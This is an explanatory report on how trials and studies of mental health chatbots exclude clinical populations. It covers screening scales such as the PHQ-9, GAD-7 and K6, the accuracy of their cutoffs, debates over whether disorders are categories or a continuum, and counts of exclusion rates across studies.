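# Exclusion of Clinical Populations from Studies of Mental Health Chatbots

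## What a mental health chatbot is and how a study chooses its participants

A mental health chatbot, which researchers also call a conversational agent, is a computer program that converses with a user to relieve distress or treat a mental health problem. Researchers have run dozens of trials of these programs, mostly on depression and anxiety. Every trial has rules about who may take part. Exclusion criteria are rules that bar people who would otherwise be eligible, and in chatbot research they often bar people with severe mental illness, suicidal thoughts, substance use problems or serious physical illness. Many trials admit only people with no disorder or with mild symptoms. Researchers usually give safety as the reason for these restrictions.

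### Kinds of chatbot

The idea of a mental health chatbot is about sixty years old. ELIZA, a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, picked a keyword out of what the user typed and turned it into a question. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (2026) gives the example of a user who mentions her mother and is asked to say more about her mother. To Weizenbaum's surprise, people found this comforting.

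ELIZA was a rule-based chatbot, meaning its replies followed rules that a programmer had written in advance. A current example is STARS (Scalable Technology for Adolescents and youth to Reduce Stress), which the World Health Organization (WHO) developed for young people living with adversity. In Jordan its chatbot is called Salam. It teaches techniques from cognitive behavioral therapy, a treatment that works on habits of thought and action, in ten lessons of about 20 minutes each. The user picks from a short list of replies, and a decision tree determines which prewritten message comes next, so a clinician can read every message before any patient does. According to *The development of a World Health Organization transdiagnostic chatbot intervention* (2025), users get a feeling of choice, but all of them receive the same content. De Graaff, Habashneh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation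 of a Guided Chatbot Intervention for Young People in Jordan*, explain that WHO preferred rules to artificial intelligence because AI chatbots were then very new and rules gave more predictability and control.

A generative chatbot runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from huge amounts of text to compose new text. The chatbot writes each reply anew from the user's words, the conversation so far and its developer's instructions. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) lists Slingshot AI's Ash among current generative chatbots.

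The line between rule-based and AI-driven chatbots is no longer clear, and the labels in older studies need checking. Wysa began as a rule-based chatbot and now uses generative AI inside a fixed framework. Golden and Aboujaoude classify Woebot, which many regard as the first "therapy chatbot" and which closed in 2025, as rule-based. But Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong (2026) surveyed 14 earlier reviews in *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* and report that one counts Woebot as AI-driven. They also describe an intermediate type, the retrieval-based chatbot, which uses some machine learning to select the best match from prewritten replies.

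Chatbots also differ in purpose. STARS and Ash were built for mental health, while ChatGPT is a general-purpose chatbot that many people also use for emotional support. In surveys in Germany, Britain and the United States, roughly 25% to 50% of respondents said they used general-purpose chatbots for their mental health, but hardly anyone has measured the share among psychiatric patients. Researchers have begun to compare the two kinds of chatbot. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) assigned 147 adults to a purpose-built generative chatbot named ChatMind, to ChatGPT, or to a control group with no chatbot, for three weeks. Both chatbot groups improved more than the control group on one of two depression scales. ChatMind did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure, though a pilot of this size could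 easily have missed a small difference.

### One applicant's path through a trial

Most of the evidence on whether mental health chatbots help comes from randomized trials, in which researchers assign participants to groups at random so that, apart from chance differences, the groups differ only in the treatment they get. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a recent trial that illustrates the usual steps. It tested Kai, a purpose-built chatbot that runs inside WhatsApp or iMessage and combines structured exercises with open conversation, with university students in Israel. A hypothetical applicant, Noa, is 22, anxious and sleeping badly.

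Before Noa hears of the trial, the researchers have written their criteria for choosing participants into a plan, and an ethics committee has approved it. An ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the United States, judges whether a planned study protects its participants well enough to go ahead. One at Reichman University approved the Kai trial, and the STARS pilot needed approval from two, one at the University of Jordan and one at WHO.

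Noa then has to come across the advertisement. Shoshani and colleagues recruited through social media, university mailing lists and digital adverts. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026), a trial in China, used online posters titled "AI Psychotherapy Experience Recruitment". In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* (2026), Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues tested a generative chatbot from their employer, the American company Spring Health, on members of a paid panel for user experience research. The Wysa trial in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent* (2026) recruited from people whom doctors and others had referred to three talking-therapy services in London and who were waiting for treatment. The choice of channel also filters out some people before a study screens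 anyone. A student in hospital with psychosis is unlikely to answer a campus advert, and if she doesn't apply, the study won't count her among the people it excluded.

Noa taps the link and sees a consent form, where she reads what the study involves and chooses whether to take part. Consent comes before anyone knows whether she qualifies because the screening questions collect sensitive information. The STARS pilot and *Generative AI–Powered Mental Wellness Chatbot for College Student Mental Wellness* (2025) also obtained consent before screening. In the Kai trial, Noa will consent again when she completes the first full set of questionnaires.

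To pass the screening questionnaire, Noa must be distressed enough to score at least 3 on either the anxiety or the depression half of a four-question scale. Twelve applicants scored too low, and five more were outside the age range. She must also have no current psychosis, acute suicidality or severe psychiatric condition that requires immediate care, and she must not be in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication. If her family doctor has put her on an antidepressant, she is excluded, however mild her anxiety. In all, 33 applicants met one of these exclusion criteria.

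In the STARS pilot, applicants answered questions about suicide only after meeting every other condition for enrollment. The researchers did not enroll applicants at imminent risk, who saw a message urging them to seek professional care, with contact details for services in Jordan.

A questionnaire alone cannot always determine whether an applicant is eligible. Staff on the Kai trial phoned or emailed applicants whose answers were missing or unclear before confirming their eligibility. Applying a numerical cutoff takes little judgment, but staff need much more to decide whether Noa's answers meet a criterion such as "severe psychiatric conditions requiring immediate care."

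If she qualifies, a computer-generated list assigns her to one of three groups. In the study, 329 students got Kai for 12 weeks, 324 got weekly group therapy and 324 went on a waitlist. A waitlist control group goes without the treatment during the study, usually with the promise of getting it afterwards, and shows how people fare when nobody intervenes. Anxiety scores fell by about 0.9 points on a 21-point scale in the Kai group and rose by about 1.2 in the waitlist group. More than half of Kai's two-point advantage over the waitlist came from the waitlisted students getting worse.

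While the trial runs, researchers should record adverse events. An adverse event is any harmful occurrence during a study, whether or not the intervention caused it, so both a suicide attempt and a broken leg count. Researchers can also use these records to decide whether to end someone's participation. Under the international guideline on good clinical practice, which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes and which covers trials of medicines, a trial should have a plan for getting safety information to the investigator in time to decide on a participant's care and whether the participant should continue. De Graaff and colleagues reported no adverse events among their 60 participants, and Kuta and colleagues reported none among their 147. Both samples were small, and both teams had already screened out people they thought were at higher risk.

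Three months after the program ends, Noa gets a last set of questionnaires. Of the 977 students who started, 629 (64%) completed this set. Leaving a trial also narrows the group that the final results are based on, though it is different from being excluded.

### Where applicants drop out, in numbers

Readers can follow most of this path in a published trial because journals expect it to be reported. The *CONSORT 2025 statement*, the current guideline for reporting randomized trials, has a 30-item checklist and a diagram of how many people went through each stage. These numbers vary very widely between chatbot studies.

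| Study | Chatbot | Screened | Eligible | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoshani and colleagues | Kai, Israel | 1,032 | 982 | 977 |
| de Graaff and colleagues | STARS, Jordan | 476 | 160 | 60 |
| Graupensperger and colleagues | Spring Health prototype, United States | 3,406 | 184 | 125 |

About 95% of the people screened for the Kai trial were eligible, compared with 34% in the Jordan trial and 5% in the Spring Health study, which had no comparison group. These percentages don't measure how strictly each team excluded people with mental illness. The most common reasons for rejection at Spring Health were living in the wrong US state, having too few symptoms and already receiving some form of mental health care. The team also excluded anyone with serious mental illness or any suicidal thoughts in the previous two weeks, but how many people this affected is unknown because the online screener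 stopped at the first disqualifying answer. A suicidal person in an ineligible state may have been recorded only as living in the wrong state.

In the Jordanian trial, 100 people qualified but did not enter. Of these, 54 did not respond when the project manager called, and 12 said they did not want to take part. The exclusion criteria did not rule these people out, but anyone too depressed to answer the phone is missing from the results, just like those who failed the questionnaire.

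### Trial, review and product

The decisions described so far all concern whom a trial enrolls. Two other decisions are easy to confuse with enrollment because they are described in much the same words.

Some exclusions happen in reviews, when reviewers choose which trials to count. *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots* (Du, Ren and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 15 studies in a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of separate results. Its criteria left out people at risk of suicide and people with psychotic disorders, a category in which it included both schizophrenia and bipolar disorder (psychiatric manuals list bipolar disorder separately). Under those criteria, even an excellent chatbot trial in people with bipolar disorder would be left out. The absence of such patients from the pooled result is therefore not evidence that researchers never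 enrolled them.

The survey by Tieu and colleagues includes a review of 15 trials of chatbots for young people. One trial studied a clinical population, six studied a subclinical one and eight a nonclinical one. Those proportions may reflect which trials researchers chose to run or which ones the reviewers chose to include, and readers can tell which only from the review's criteria.

The company or agency behind a chatbot makes the other decision, which is who the product is for. Spring Health built its chatbot for adults with mild to moderate anxiety or depressive symptoms. ChatGPT is not intended for any particular group of patients, and people can start using it without being asked about a diagnosis.

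A product's intended audience often shapes who can join a trial. Graupensperger and colleagues excluded people with serious mental illness from their pilot because nobody had yet evaluated the app for complex clinical needs. Kuta and colleagues recruited partly through notifications in VOS, a wellness app from ChatMind's parent company that is aimed at a general, nonclinical public. To reduce the risk of distress, they excluded anyone in treatment for a psychiatric condition, but recruiting through VOS had probably tilted the sample toward healthier people even before screening. A trial can also be narrower than the product's audience. Kuta's team excluded psychiatric patients from a study involving three weeks of ChatGPT use, although those patients could use ChatGPT at home.

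A trial's external validity is how far its results hold for people and settings outside it. This is in doubt when the enrolled group is narrower than the group of users. Shoshani and colleagues studied distressed young adults without acute psychiatric conditions, and they write that this limits how far their findings apply to people with more severe illness. The trial offers no direct evidence about whether Kai would help or hurt the version of Noa who takes an antidepressant.

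A study's results sometimes apply to more people than a cautious reader would assume. In the full trial of STARS, with 344 distressed young adults, Bryant, de Graaff and colleagues (2026) found moderate to large benefits for anxiety and depression three months after treatment (*A guided chatbot-based psychological intervention for psychologically distressed older adolescents*). Participants with more severe symptoms benefited about as much as the rest, which the researchers could find out only because they had included them. This report examines which people chatbot researchers exclude, their reasons for doing so, and whether those reasons are sound.

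## Non-clinical, subclinical, clinical and severe: what the terms mean

Noa, the hypothetical applicant, would be excluded from the Kai trial if she took an antidepressant, however mild her anxiety, but her prescription might not have mattered in another study. *Talking to an AI Mirror* (Shirvani, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a generative chatbot that imitates the user's writing style and poses as their future self. The study excluded people who had recently changed medication or treatment, but its participants included people who had received therapy, medication or both for conditions such as depression and substance use disorders. Both teams wanted to exclude applicants who were too unwell for the study, but they had different ideas of what that meant.

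### The four terms

"Non-clinical" has two senses. In the loose sense, a non-clinical sample is made up of people who were not selected for having a disorder, such as students who answer a campus advert. Some of them will have depression anyway. In the strict sense, researchers have screened for disorders and excluded anyone who has one. Papers do not always make clear which sense applies. *Self-Care and Mental Health* (Fang, Wang and Fu, 2027), a review prepared for a conference, covered 91 papers on self-care technology, from chatbots to stress trackers. Some of those papers described their participants only as "healthy".

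Subclinical symptoms fall short of a diagnosis or a scale's cutoff. *The PHQ-9* (Kroenke, Spitzer and Williams, 2001) sets exact thresholds for depression. Under its criteria, a person has major depression if at least five of nine symptoms have been present on more than half the days in the past two weeks, and one of the five is low mood or loss of interest. A person with two to four symptoms, again including low mood or loss of interest, has "other depressive disorder", which the paper classes as subthreshold. So one researcher may describe a person with four symptoms as subclinical, while another describes the same person as having a disorder.

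A clinical population consists of people who have a diagnosis, score above a clinical cutoff or are in treatment. Researchers should specify which criterion they used, because many people meet only one.

"Severe" on its own usually refers to current symptoms, such as those behind a very high score on a depression scale. Severe mental illness is a disorder that seriously impairs daily life, and many writers use the phrase as shorthand for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and severe depression. The official US term is "serious mental illness", which the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration defined in 1993. It covers adults who, at any time in the past year, have had a diagnosable mental, behavioral or emotional disorder that substantially interfered with or limited one or more major life activities. Substance use disorders and developmental disorders do not count unless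 the person also has another qualifying disorder. No diagnosis is sufficient by itself, so schizophrenia, like an anxiety disorder, meets the definition only if it has impaired the person's life to this degree.

### Five measures

Researchers use at least five measures to separate non-clinical, subclinical, clinical and severe groups. Diagnosis is a judgment that a person's symptoms meet the criteria in a psychiatric manual. The symptom score is the total on a questionnaire. Impairment is how far the symptoms keep the person from working, studying or running a household. Treatment status is whether the person is in therapy or on medication. Immediate risk is the chance that the person will soon come to serious harm, usually by suicide.

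These measures often disagree. The PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale developed by Kroenke's team, ends with an additional, unscored question about how difficult the symptoms have made work, home life and relationships. Among family doctors' and general medical patients, only 57% of those with scores in the severe range answered "very" or "extremely" difficult, while 10% of those in the mild range did.

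Many studies combine several measures in one screener. Shirvani and colleagues excluded people with suicidal or homicidal thoughts (immediate risk), people who said they had severe problems and great difficulty coping (severity and impairment together), and people whose treatment had just changed. They did not exclude anyone for a diagnosis alone. Other studies rely heavily on diagnosis. Fang and colleagues found studies that excluded people for past diagnoses, suspected diagnoses, or any mental health diagnosis, even one unrelated to the study's topic. The broadest of these rules would exclude a 30-year-old woman from a study of workplace stress because she had an eating disorder at 15.

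### Severity scales and their cutoffs

The symptom score looks like the most exact of the five measures. The PHQ-9 scores each symptom over the last two weeks from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"). *A Brief Measure for Assessing Generalized Anxiety Disorder* (Spitzer, Kroenke and colleagues, 2006) introduced the GAD-7, which does the same for seven symptoms of anxiety. The Kessler scales, the ten-question K10 and the six-question K6, measure general distress over the past month rather than any one disorder, with questions on feelings such as nervousness and hopelessness.

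| Scale | Range | Where the bands begin |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 0–27 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 moderately severe, 20 severe |
| GAD-7 | 0–21 | 5 mild, 10 moderate, 15 severe |
| K10 (bands used in Australian surveys) | 10–50 | 16 moderate, 22 high, 30 very high |
| K6 | 0–24 | 5 moderate distress, 13 probable serious mental illness |

Kroenke and colleagues say they chose cut points of 5, 10, 15 and 20 partly because clinicians can easily remember them, and partly because moving the cut points made no noticeable difference to how closely the scores followed patients' functioning. The GAD-7 bands follow the same pattern.

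Other researchers have set different bands by comparing the PHQ-9 with another scale. In *Validation and calibration of the patient health questionnaire (PHQ-9) in Argentina*, the bands that best matched the Beck Depression Inventory, another questionnaire, started "severe" at 15. *The reliability and validity of PHQ-9 in patients with major depressive disorder*, a study in a psychiatric hospital, compared the PHQ-9 with the Hamilton scale, which a clinician completes, and started "severe" at 21. The conversion from the Hamilton scale is rough, because Hamilton scores explained only 37% of the variation in PHQ-9 scores. A score of 17 counts as severe depression under the Argentine bands but moderate under the hospital's.

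Kessler scores are confusing for a different reason. Shirvani's team report a mean Kessler score of 7.68 and describe it as low to mild distress. The lowest possible score on the K10 is usually 10, so they must have used the K6 or scored the K10 from zero. If they used the K6, their mean falls in the range that other researchers label moderate.

### What a cutoff gets wrong

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a cutoff detects a disorder. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disorder who score at or above the cutoff. Specificity is the share of people without the disorder who score below it. To calculate them, researchers give the questionnaire to a large group, interview the same people to establish who has the disorder, and compare the results.

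*Accuracy of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening to detect major depression* (Negeri, Levis and colleagues, 2021) provides the best estimates for the PHQ-9, using pooled individual data on 44,503 people from 100 studies. At the standard cutoff of 10, sensitivity and specificity were both 85% compared with the type of interview closest to a clinician's own assessment.

Suppose 1,000 people apply to a chatbot study and 100 of them have major depression, about the proportion in the pooled data. A cutoff of 10 flags 85 of the 100 and misses 15. It also flags 135 of the 900 applicants without major depression. The cutoff therefore misclassifies 150 people, and only 85 of the 220 it flags, or 39%, have the disorder. The table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher cutoff.

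| PHQ-9 cutoff | Depressed, flagged | Depressed, missed | Not depressed, flagged | Total misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 98 | 2 | 423 | 425 |
| 10 | 85 | 15 | 135 | 150 |
| 15 | 52 | 48 | 36 | 84 |

The cutoff of 15 produces the fewest errors but misses almost half of the people with major depression. Whether that is acceptable depends on the study's purpose. Researchers who recruit a non-clinical sample by excluding everyone who scores 10 or more would reject 135 people who don't have major depression and enroll 15 who do. If they used the same cutoff to recruit a clinical sample, those 135 people would make up most of their "depressed" participants. Negeri and colleagues write that there is no clinical reason to prefer the cutoff with the best combined sensitivity and specificity, and that the choice should depend on the harms and benefits of each kind of error.

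People who sign up for a mental health chatbot are probably more depressed than the patients in these studies, which left out anyone recruited because of known symptoms. If 200 of the 1,000 applicants had major depression, the cutoff of 10 would still misclassify 150, but 59% of those flagged would have the disorder. The cutoff's sensitivity also depends on the interview it is compared with, and was 74% instead of 85% against a short structured interview that needs no clinical training.

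The GAD-7 has proved less sensitive than its first study suggested. That study, by Spitzer and colleagues, reported a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82% at a cutoff of 10. *Generalized anxiety disorder 7-item (GAD-7) and 2-item (GAD-2) scales* (Aktürk, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2025), a review of 48 studies, put sensitivity for generalized anxiety disorder at 64% and specificity at 91%, and found a sensitivity of 48% for anxiety disorders of any kind. A study that screens out everyone with a GAD-7 score of 10 or more can therefore expect to keep about half of the applicants who have an anxiety disorder.

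Such disappointments may arise partly because researchers often pick the best-performing cutoff and measure its accuracy in the same sample, which makes the cutoff look better than it is. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) showed this for the PHQ-9 in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* by drawing thousands of small simulated studies from the pooled data. The "optimal" cutoffs in the real studies ranged from 3 to 18, and much of that spread is expected by chance when a typical study has only about 20 depressed participants.

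*Screening for Serious Mental Illness in the General Population* (Kessler, Barker and colleagues, 2003) found that the K6 cutoff of 13 detected only 36% of people with serious mental illness, though it correctly cleared 96% of those without it. The misses are tolerable in a national survey, where statisticians can correct the total, but they make the cutoff a poor way to keep people with serious mental illness out of a trial.

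### Four applicants

Four people apply to a hypothetical study that is open only to people without a significant mental health problem. The researchers must choose one of the five measures to screen them. The possible rules are no psychiatric diagnosis, a PHQ-9 score below 10, no serious difficulty in daily life, no therapy or psychiatric medication, and no immediate risk of suicide.

A warehouse worker scores 22 and has been missing shifts. He has never talked to a doctor about his mood, so he has no diagnosis or treatment, and he has no thoughts of suicide. An accountant whose bipolar disorder has been in remission for two years scores 3. He takes lithium and works full time. A student scores 8 and is keeping up with her classes. She has no diagnosis or treatment, and she occasionally thinks she would be better off dead but has no plan or wish to act on it. The last applicant, a woman with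 type 2 diabetes, scores 9 and is managing at work. Her doctor has diagnosed mild depression, but she takes medication only for the diabetes.

| Applicant | Diagnosis | Symptom score | Impairment | Treatment | Immediate risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker, score 22, no diagnosis | In | Out | Out | In | In |
| Accountant, bipolar disorder in remission, score 3 | Out | In | In | Out | In |
| Student, score 8, thoughts of death | In | In | In | In | Depends on the rule |
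| Woman with diabetes and mild depression, score 9 | Out | In | In | In | In |

The worker meets the diagnosis rule only because nobody has examined him. The University of Washington's *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)*, a guide for clinicians, recommends starting medication immediately at his score. In the original PHQ-9 study, a mental health professional interviewed 19 people who had scored 20 or more. Fourteen had major depression, three had another depressive disorder and two had neither. A study that asks applicants whether they have ever received a diagnosis will therefore admit some of the most depressed applicants if they have stayed away from doctors.

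The accountant's PHQ-9 score of 3 probably reflects his current mood accurately. Of the 357 interviewed patients who scored below 5, only nine had any depressive disorder. But the PHQ-9 has no question about mania, and clinicians using it are expected to rule out a past manic episode before they diagnose depression. A study that screened only with the PHQ-9 would miss his bipolar disorder.

These two men also show how much the official US definition of serious mental illness differs from the shorthand. The worker very likely meets the definition, because it doesn't require an actual diagnosis and his disorder is making him lose shifts. The accountant has one of the illnesses on the usual list but has functioned well all year. The 1993 definition also covers people who would have been impaired without treatment, so whether he meets it depends on a guess about how he would have functioned without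 lithium.

The student meets every entry criterion except possibly the one for suicide risk. She is eligible if the study excludes only people with a suicide plan or intent, but not if it excludes anyone who reports any thought of death on the ninth question of the PHQ-9. Most people with scores like hers have no depressive disorder. Of the 120 interviewed patients who scored from 5 to 9, 93 had none, 23 had a subthreshold depressive disorder and four had major depression.

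Tiredness, poor sleep and changes in appetite add to the PHQ-9 score whatever their cause, and diabetes can cause all three, so the woman with diabetes could pass the cutoff of 10 without becoming any sadder. In *Diagnostic accuracy of depression questionnaires in adult patients with diabetes*, the pooled specificity at that cutoff was about 80%, a little below the 85% in Negeri's data, though the estimate is so imprecise that there may be no real difference. If the chatbot study also excludes people with serious physical illness, she may be excluded for a reason unrelated to her depression.

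A study that applied all five rules would exclude the worker, the accountant and the woman with diabetes, and would keep the student only if it allowed participants with passing thoughts of death. All three excluded people would count as "clinical" in the paper's list of exclusions, although they have very little in common.

### Categories or a continuum

If there were a sharp boundary between illness and health, these disagreements would just be errors in locating it. Psychiatric manuals are written as if there were one, at least for practical purposes. For example, a diagnosis of major depression requires at least five symptoms, so someone with four does not qualify. Categories like this are useful to clinicians, who have to decide whether or not to treat someone. Some disorders may also be distinct conditions rather than more severe forms of ordinary unhappiness.

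The rival view is that most disorders are the far end of something everyone has to some degree. The PHQ-9 data fit this view well. On a scale of social functioning where 100 is best, primary care patients averaged 92 in the minimal depression band, then 77, 65, 55 and 40 in the four higher bands, with no unusual drop at the cutoff of 10. The duration rules look just as arbitrary. A diagnosis of generalized anxiety disorder requires six months of symptoms, but Spitzer's team cite a national survey in which people whose episodes had lasted one to five months were much like those who had been ill for longer.

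A smooth decline in average functioning is consistent with a continuum, but it would also occur if there were two distinct groups, ill and well, and the proportion of ill people rose from band to band. The psychologist Paul Meehl developed a family of statistical tests, called taxometric methods, to tell these two situations apart. For example, researchers could sort people by how badly they sleep and measure the correlation between low mood and guilt at each level. The correlation would peak at the middle levels if there were two groups, but not if there were a continuum. With two groups, nearly all of the good sleepers are well and nearly all of the worst sleepers are ill, and the two symptoms are only loosely related within either group. In the middle, where the groups mix, a person with low mood probably belongs to the ill group and so probably feels guilty too.

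*Dimensions over Categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020) pooled 317 findings from tests of this kind. Results that favored a continuum outnumbered those that favored a category by five to one, and psychiatric conditions were no more likely than normal personality traits to look like categories. The few plausible exceptions included autism, alcohol use disorder and suicide risk. Chatbot studies often exclude people for suicide risk or problems with alcohol. But the case for a natural boundary is weak for depression and anxiety, which most of these chatbots are meant to relieve.

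Some researchers have tried to replace the categories. *The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology* (Kotov, Krueger and colleagues, 2017) groups symptoms by how often they occur together, so depression and generalized anxiety both fall under a broad "internalizing" dimension. Consistent with this grouping, scores on the GAD-7 and an eight-question version of the PHQ-9 have a correlation of 0.75 in Spitzer's data. But Spitzer's team also found that the questions separated cleanly into an anxiety factor and a depression factor, and more than half of their patients with severe anxiety scores did not have severe depression scores. A model like Kotov's can accommodate both results because its broad dimensions divide into narrower ones. The model has no built-in cutoff for deciding who needs treatment or who should be excluded from a trial.

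The sociologist Corey Keyes also objected to a single line from sick to well, arguing that well-being is a separate continuum from mental illness. It runs from "languishing", a life that feels empty and stagnant, to "flourishing". In *The Mental Health Continuum* (2002), he analyzed a survey of 3,032 American adults. About 12% were languishing although they had not had a major depressive episode in the past year. Of the 14% who had had an episode, about two-thirds were not languishing. The two continua are related, but a low depression score is weak evidence that a person is doing well.

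These views lead to different advice about cutoffs. If disorders are categories, a cutoff is an imperfect way to detect them, and researchers should look for a better one or use a diagnostic interview instead. If disorders are continua, there is no boundary to detect. An applicant who scores 9 is nearly the same as one who scores 11, so researchers who reject the second need a reason based on consequences, such as evidence that people above the cutoff come to more harm. On Keyes's view, a study of healthy people should also measure well-being, because a sample with few symptoms may include many people who are languishing and could use help.

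The evidence favors the view that depression and anxiety lie on a continuum of severity. A trial still needs an entry rule, and a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 is reasonable if the researchers can explain what they expect to go wrong above that score, rather than just saying that depression begins there.

### Why status can change within weeks

Any measure a study uses records an applicant's status on one day, and some of the change afterward is noise. Kroenke and colleagues had patients answer the PHQ-9 at a clinic and again by telephone within 48 hours. The average barely changed, from 5.08 to 5.03, but the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, so individual scores shifted. With that correlation and a similar spread of scores both times, people who score 10 at the clinic will average about 9.2 on the phone. Many applicants whom a study rejects for scoring 10 would have passed two days later,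 with no change in their condition.

Over longer periods the condition also changes. In the psychiatric hospital study, 54 patients repeated the PHQ-9 after two weeks, when it covered an entirely new fortnight. The correlation between the two scores was 0.74, which reflects both noise and any real change. Anxiety often lasts longer. Of the 433 patients in Spitzer's study with GAD-7 scores of 10 or more, 96% had had symptoms for at least a month and 67% for at least six months. The remaining third had fairly recent symptoms that might have passed soon.

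Treatment status can change in a day. If the warehouse worker sees a doctor on Monday, he may have a diagnosis and a prescription by the evening, and diagnosis and treatment rules that would have admitted him that morning would then exclude him. Diagnoses such as bipolar disorder tend to stay on a person's record for life, even though mood episodes come and go. The accountant could pass a symptom screen in March and be manic in May, halfway through a 12-week trial like Kai's. A study that screens only at enrollment would still count him as a non-clinical participant.

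## How often studies exclude people with mental health conditions

Studies of mental health technology commonly have rules that would exclude people with bipolar disorder or severe depression. It is unclear exactly how common these rules are, because many papers do not report who was eligible. A team that counted in one research field found that somewhere between a third and four-fifths of studies of tools for a general audience excluded people with symptoms or a diagnosis.

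### A count from human-computer interaction research

Fang and colleagues searched for papers published between 2015 and June 2026 in the main conferences and one journal of human-computer interaction, a field in which researchers design new ways of using computers and test them with people. They kept 91 papers that presented a tool people could use on their own to look after their mental health. For each paper, they recorded separately whom the tool was for and who took part in the study.

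In 43 of the 91 papers, the tool was for the general population or the paper named no particular group. The table shows who could take part in those 43 studies.

| Eligibility rule | Papers | Share of the 43 |
|---|---|---|
| People with clinical symptoms or diagnoses excluded | 15 | 34.9% |
| No health criteria, or criteria too vague to interpret | 19 | 44.2% |
| Anyone, whatever their mental health | 7 | 16.3% |
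| Only people with high levels of stress | 2 | 4.7% |

At least 15 of the 43 papers (35%) excluded people with mental health conditions. Among the 24 papers with clear rules, the share was 63%. If all 19 papers with unclear rules also excluded them, the total would be 34 of 43, or 79%. The true figure is probably well above 35%, because some of the unclear papers described their participants as "healthy", and the researchers must have had some way of deciding who was.

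Fang and colleagues counted a tool as general if its designers set no limits on who should use it, even if they never said it was for everyone, so excluding clinical populations did not always contradict a paper's stated aims. Some papers did say their tool was for everyone, but only one acknowledged that excluding clinical populations conflicted with that goal. That paper was about MoodShaper, a virtual reality program for managing negative emotions.

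These figures cover many kinds of technology, so they don't give an exclusion rate for chatbots. Conversation and social support was the most common type of activity, but it featured in only 25 of the 91 papers and, by the team's coding, in 10 of the 43 general ones. The four papers the team cites for especially broad exclusions, such as any past diagnosis, tested a breathing aid, an augmented reality version of a therapy exercise, a cuddly robot and a stress training program with a virtual coach. The review also covers only one research community. Its authors expect journals of medical informatics and digital psychiatry to publish more work on patients and to define their intended users more carefully.

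Eleven of the 91 papers presented tools designed for people with mental disorders, including three for depression, two for eating disorders and one each for bipolar disorder and schizophrenia. One of the 11 described Pocket Skills, a conversational app that teaches coping skills to people with complex disorders and suicidal behavior. But researchers tended to design for patients separately, and to treat common problems as everyday feelings when they designed for everyone else. Of the nine papers on anxiety, for example, only one was about an anxiety disorder (panic disorder). Fang and colleagues criticize this pattern because it equates the "general" user with a healthy one.

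### Screening for the self-clone study

The study by Shirvani and colleagues, in which participants talked to a chatbot imitating their future selves, shows how this kind of exclusion affects a sample. The team screened 1,300 people through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in research. They found 271 eligible (21%) and enrolled 180.

Besides screening for risk, severity and recent changes of treatment, the team excluded people who had no current mental health concerns, did not have English as a primary language, or strongly opposed using AI for mental health. The sample therefore lacked the healthiest applicants as well as the most unwell. The paper gives one total for all these rules, so readers can't tell how many of the 1,029 ineligible people had a serious mental health problem and how many had no current concerns.

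The team made the mental health exclusions for safety reasons. Each participant first spent eight minutes comforting a fictional friend who was full of self-doubt. The software then used that conversation to copy the participant's writing style and, in one version, their way of giving support. Shirvani and colleagues warn that such a clone could also pick up harmful traits, including traces of suicidal thinking, and repeat them to the user. They had chosen this use of the technology partly because many people could test it without supervision, so a participant who became distressed would have been alone with the chatbot.

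The sample's mean Kessler score of 7.68 was almost certainly on the K6, because the paper's citation for the scale is a validation study of that version. On the K6, that mean falls in the range that other researchers classify as moderate distress.

The standard deviation of the scores was 4.36, so if they were roughly bell-shaped, about 20 to 25 of the 180 participants scored 13 or more, the K6 threshold for probable serious mental illness. Some of these would be false positives, but the paper's description of the sample as a healthy population with mild concerns still looks too optimistic. The screener relied on people's own view of whether their problems were severe and whether they were coping, and a person can believe they are coping and still get a high score.

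The exclusions may also have affected the study's main result. Participants talked for about ten minutes either to a clone or to an ordinary chatbot counselor named Sam, and then rated how engaged they had felt. Overall, the clones were no more engaging than Sam. The 64 people who found their clone believable gave average ratings of about 25 out of 30, compared with 23.4 for Sam, but the other 56 averaged only about 19. (Comparing believers with everyone who talked to Sam is also not a fair test, since chance did not decide who believed.)

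Some of the doubters had a low opinion of themselves. One wrote that it was hard to believe they could ever become a wise, centered person. If harsh self-judgment makes a clone less believable, clones may work worst for people with severe depression, and the study excluded many of them. This is only a plausible guess, because the paper does not report whether more distressed participants found their clones less believable.

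### Trials in adolescents and young adults

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (Feng, Tian and colleagues, 2025) covers only chatbots. It reviews 31 randomized trials with 29,637 participants, mostly aged 15 to 39. Some of the chatbots addressed health habits, such as quitting smoking, as well as distress. Most were rule-based, and only three of the trials tested generative systems.

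Of the 31 trials that Feng and colleagues reviewed, 12 had nonclinical samples, 11 enrolled people whose problems were identified by self-report or a screening questionnaire, and eight enrolled people with a diagnosed mental or physical condition. In total, 19 trials (61%) deliberately recruited people with a health problem. The share with clinical samples was larger than in an older review of 15 trials for young people, described by Tieu and colleagues, in which only one trial had a clinical sample. However, Feng and colleagues also count physical diagnoses as clinical.

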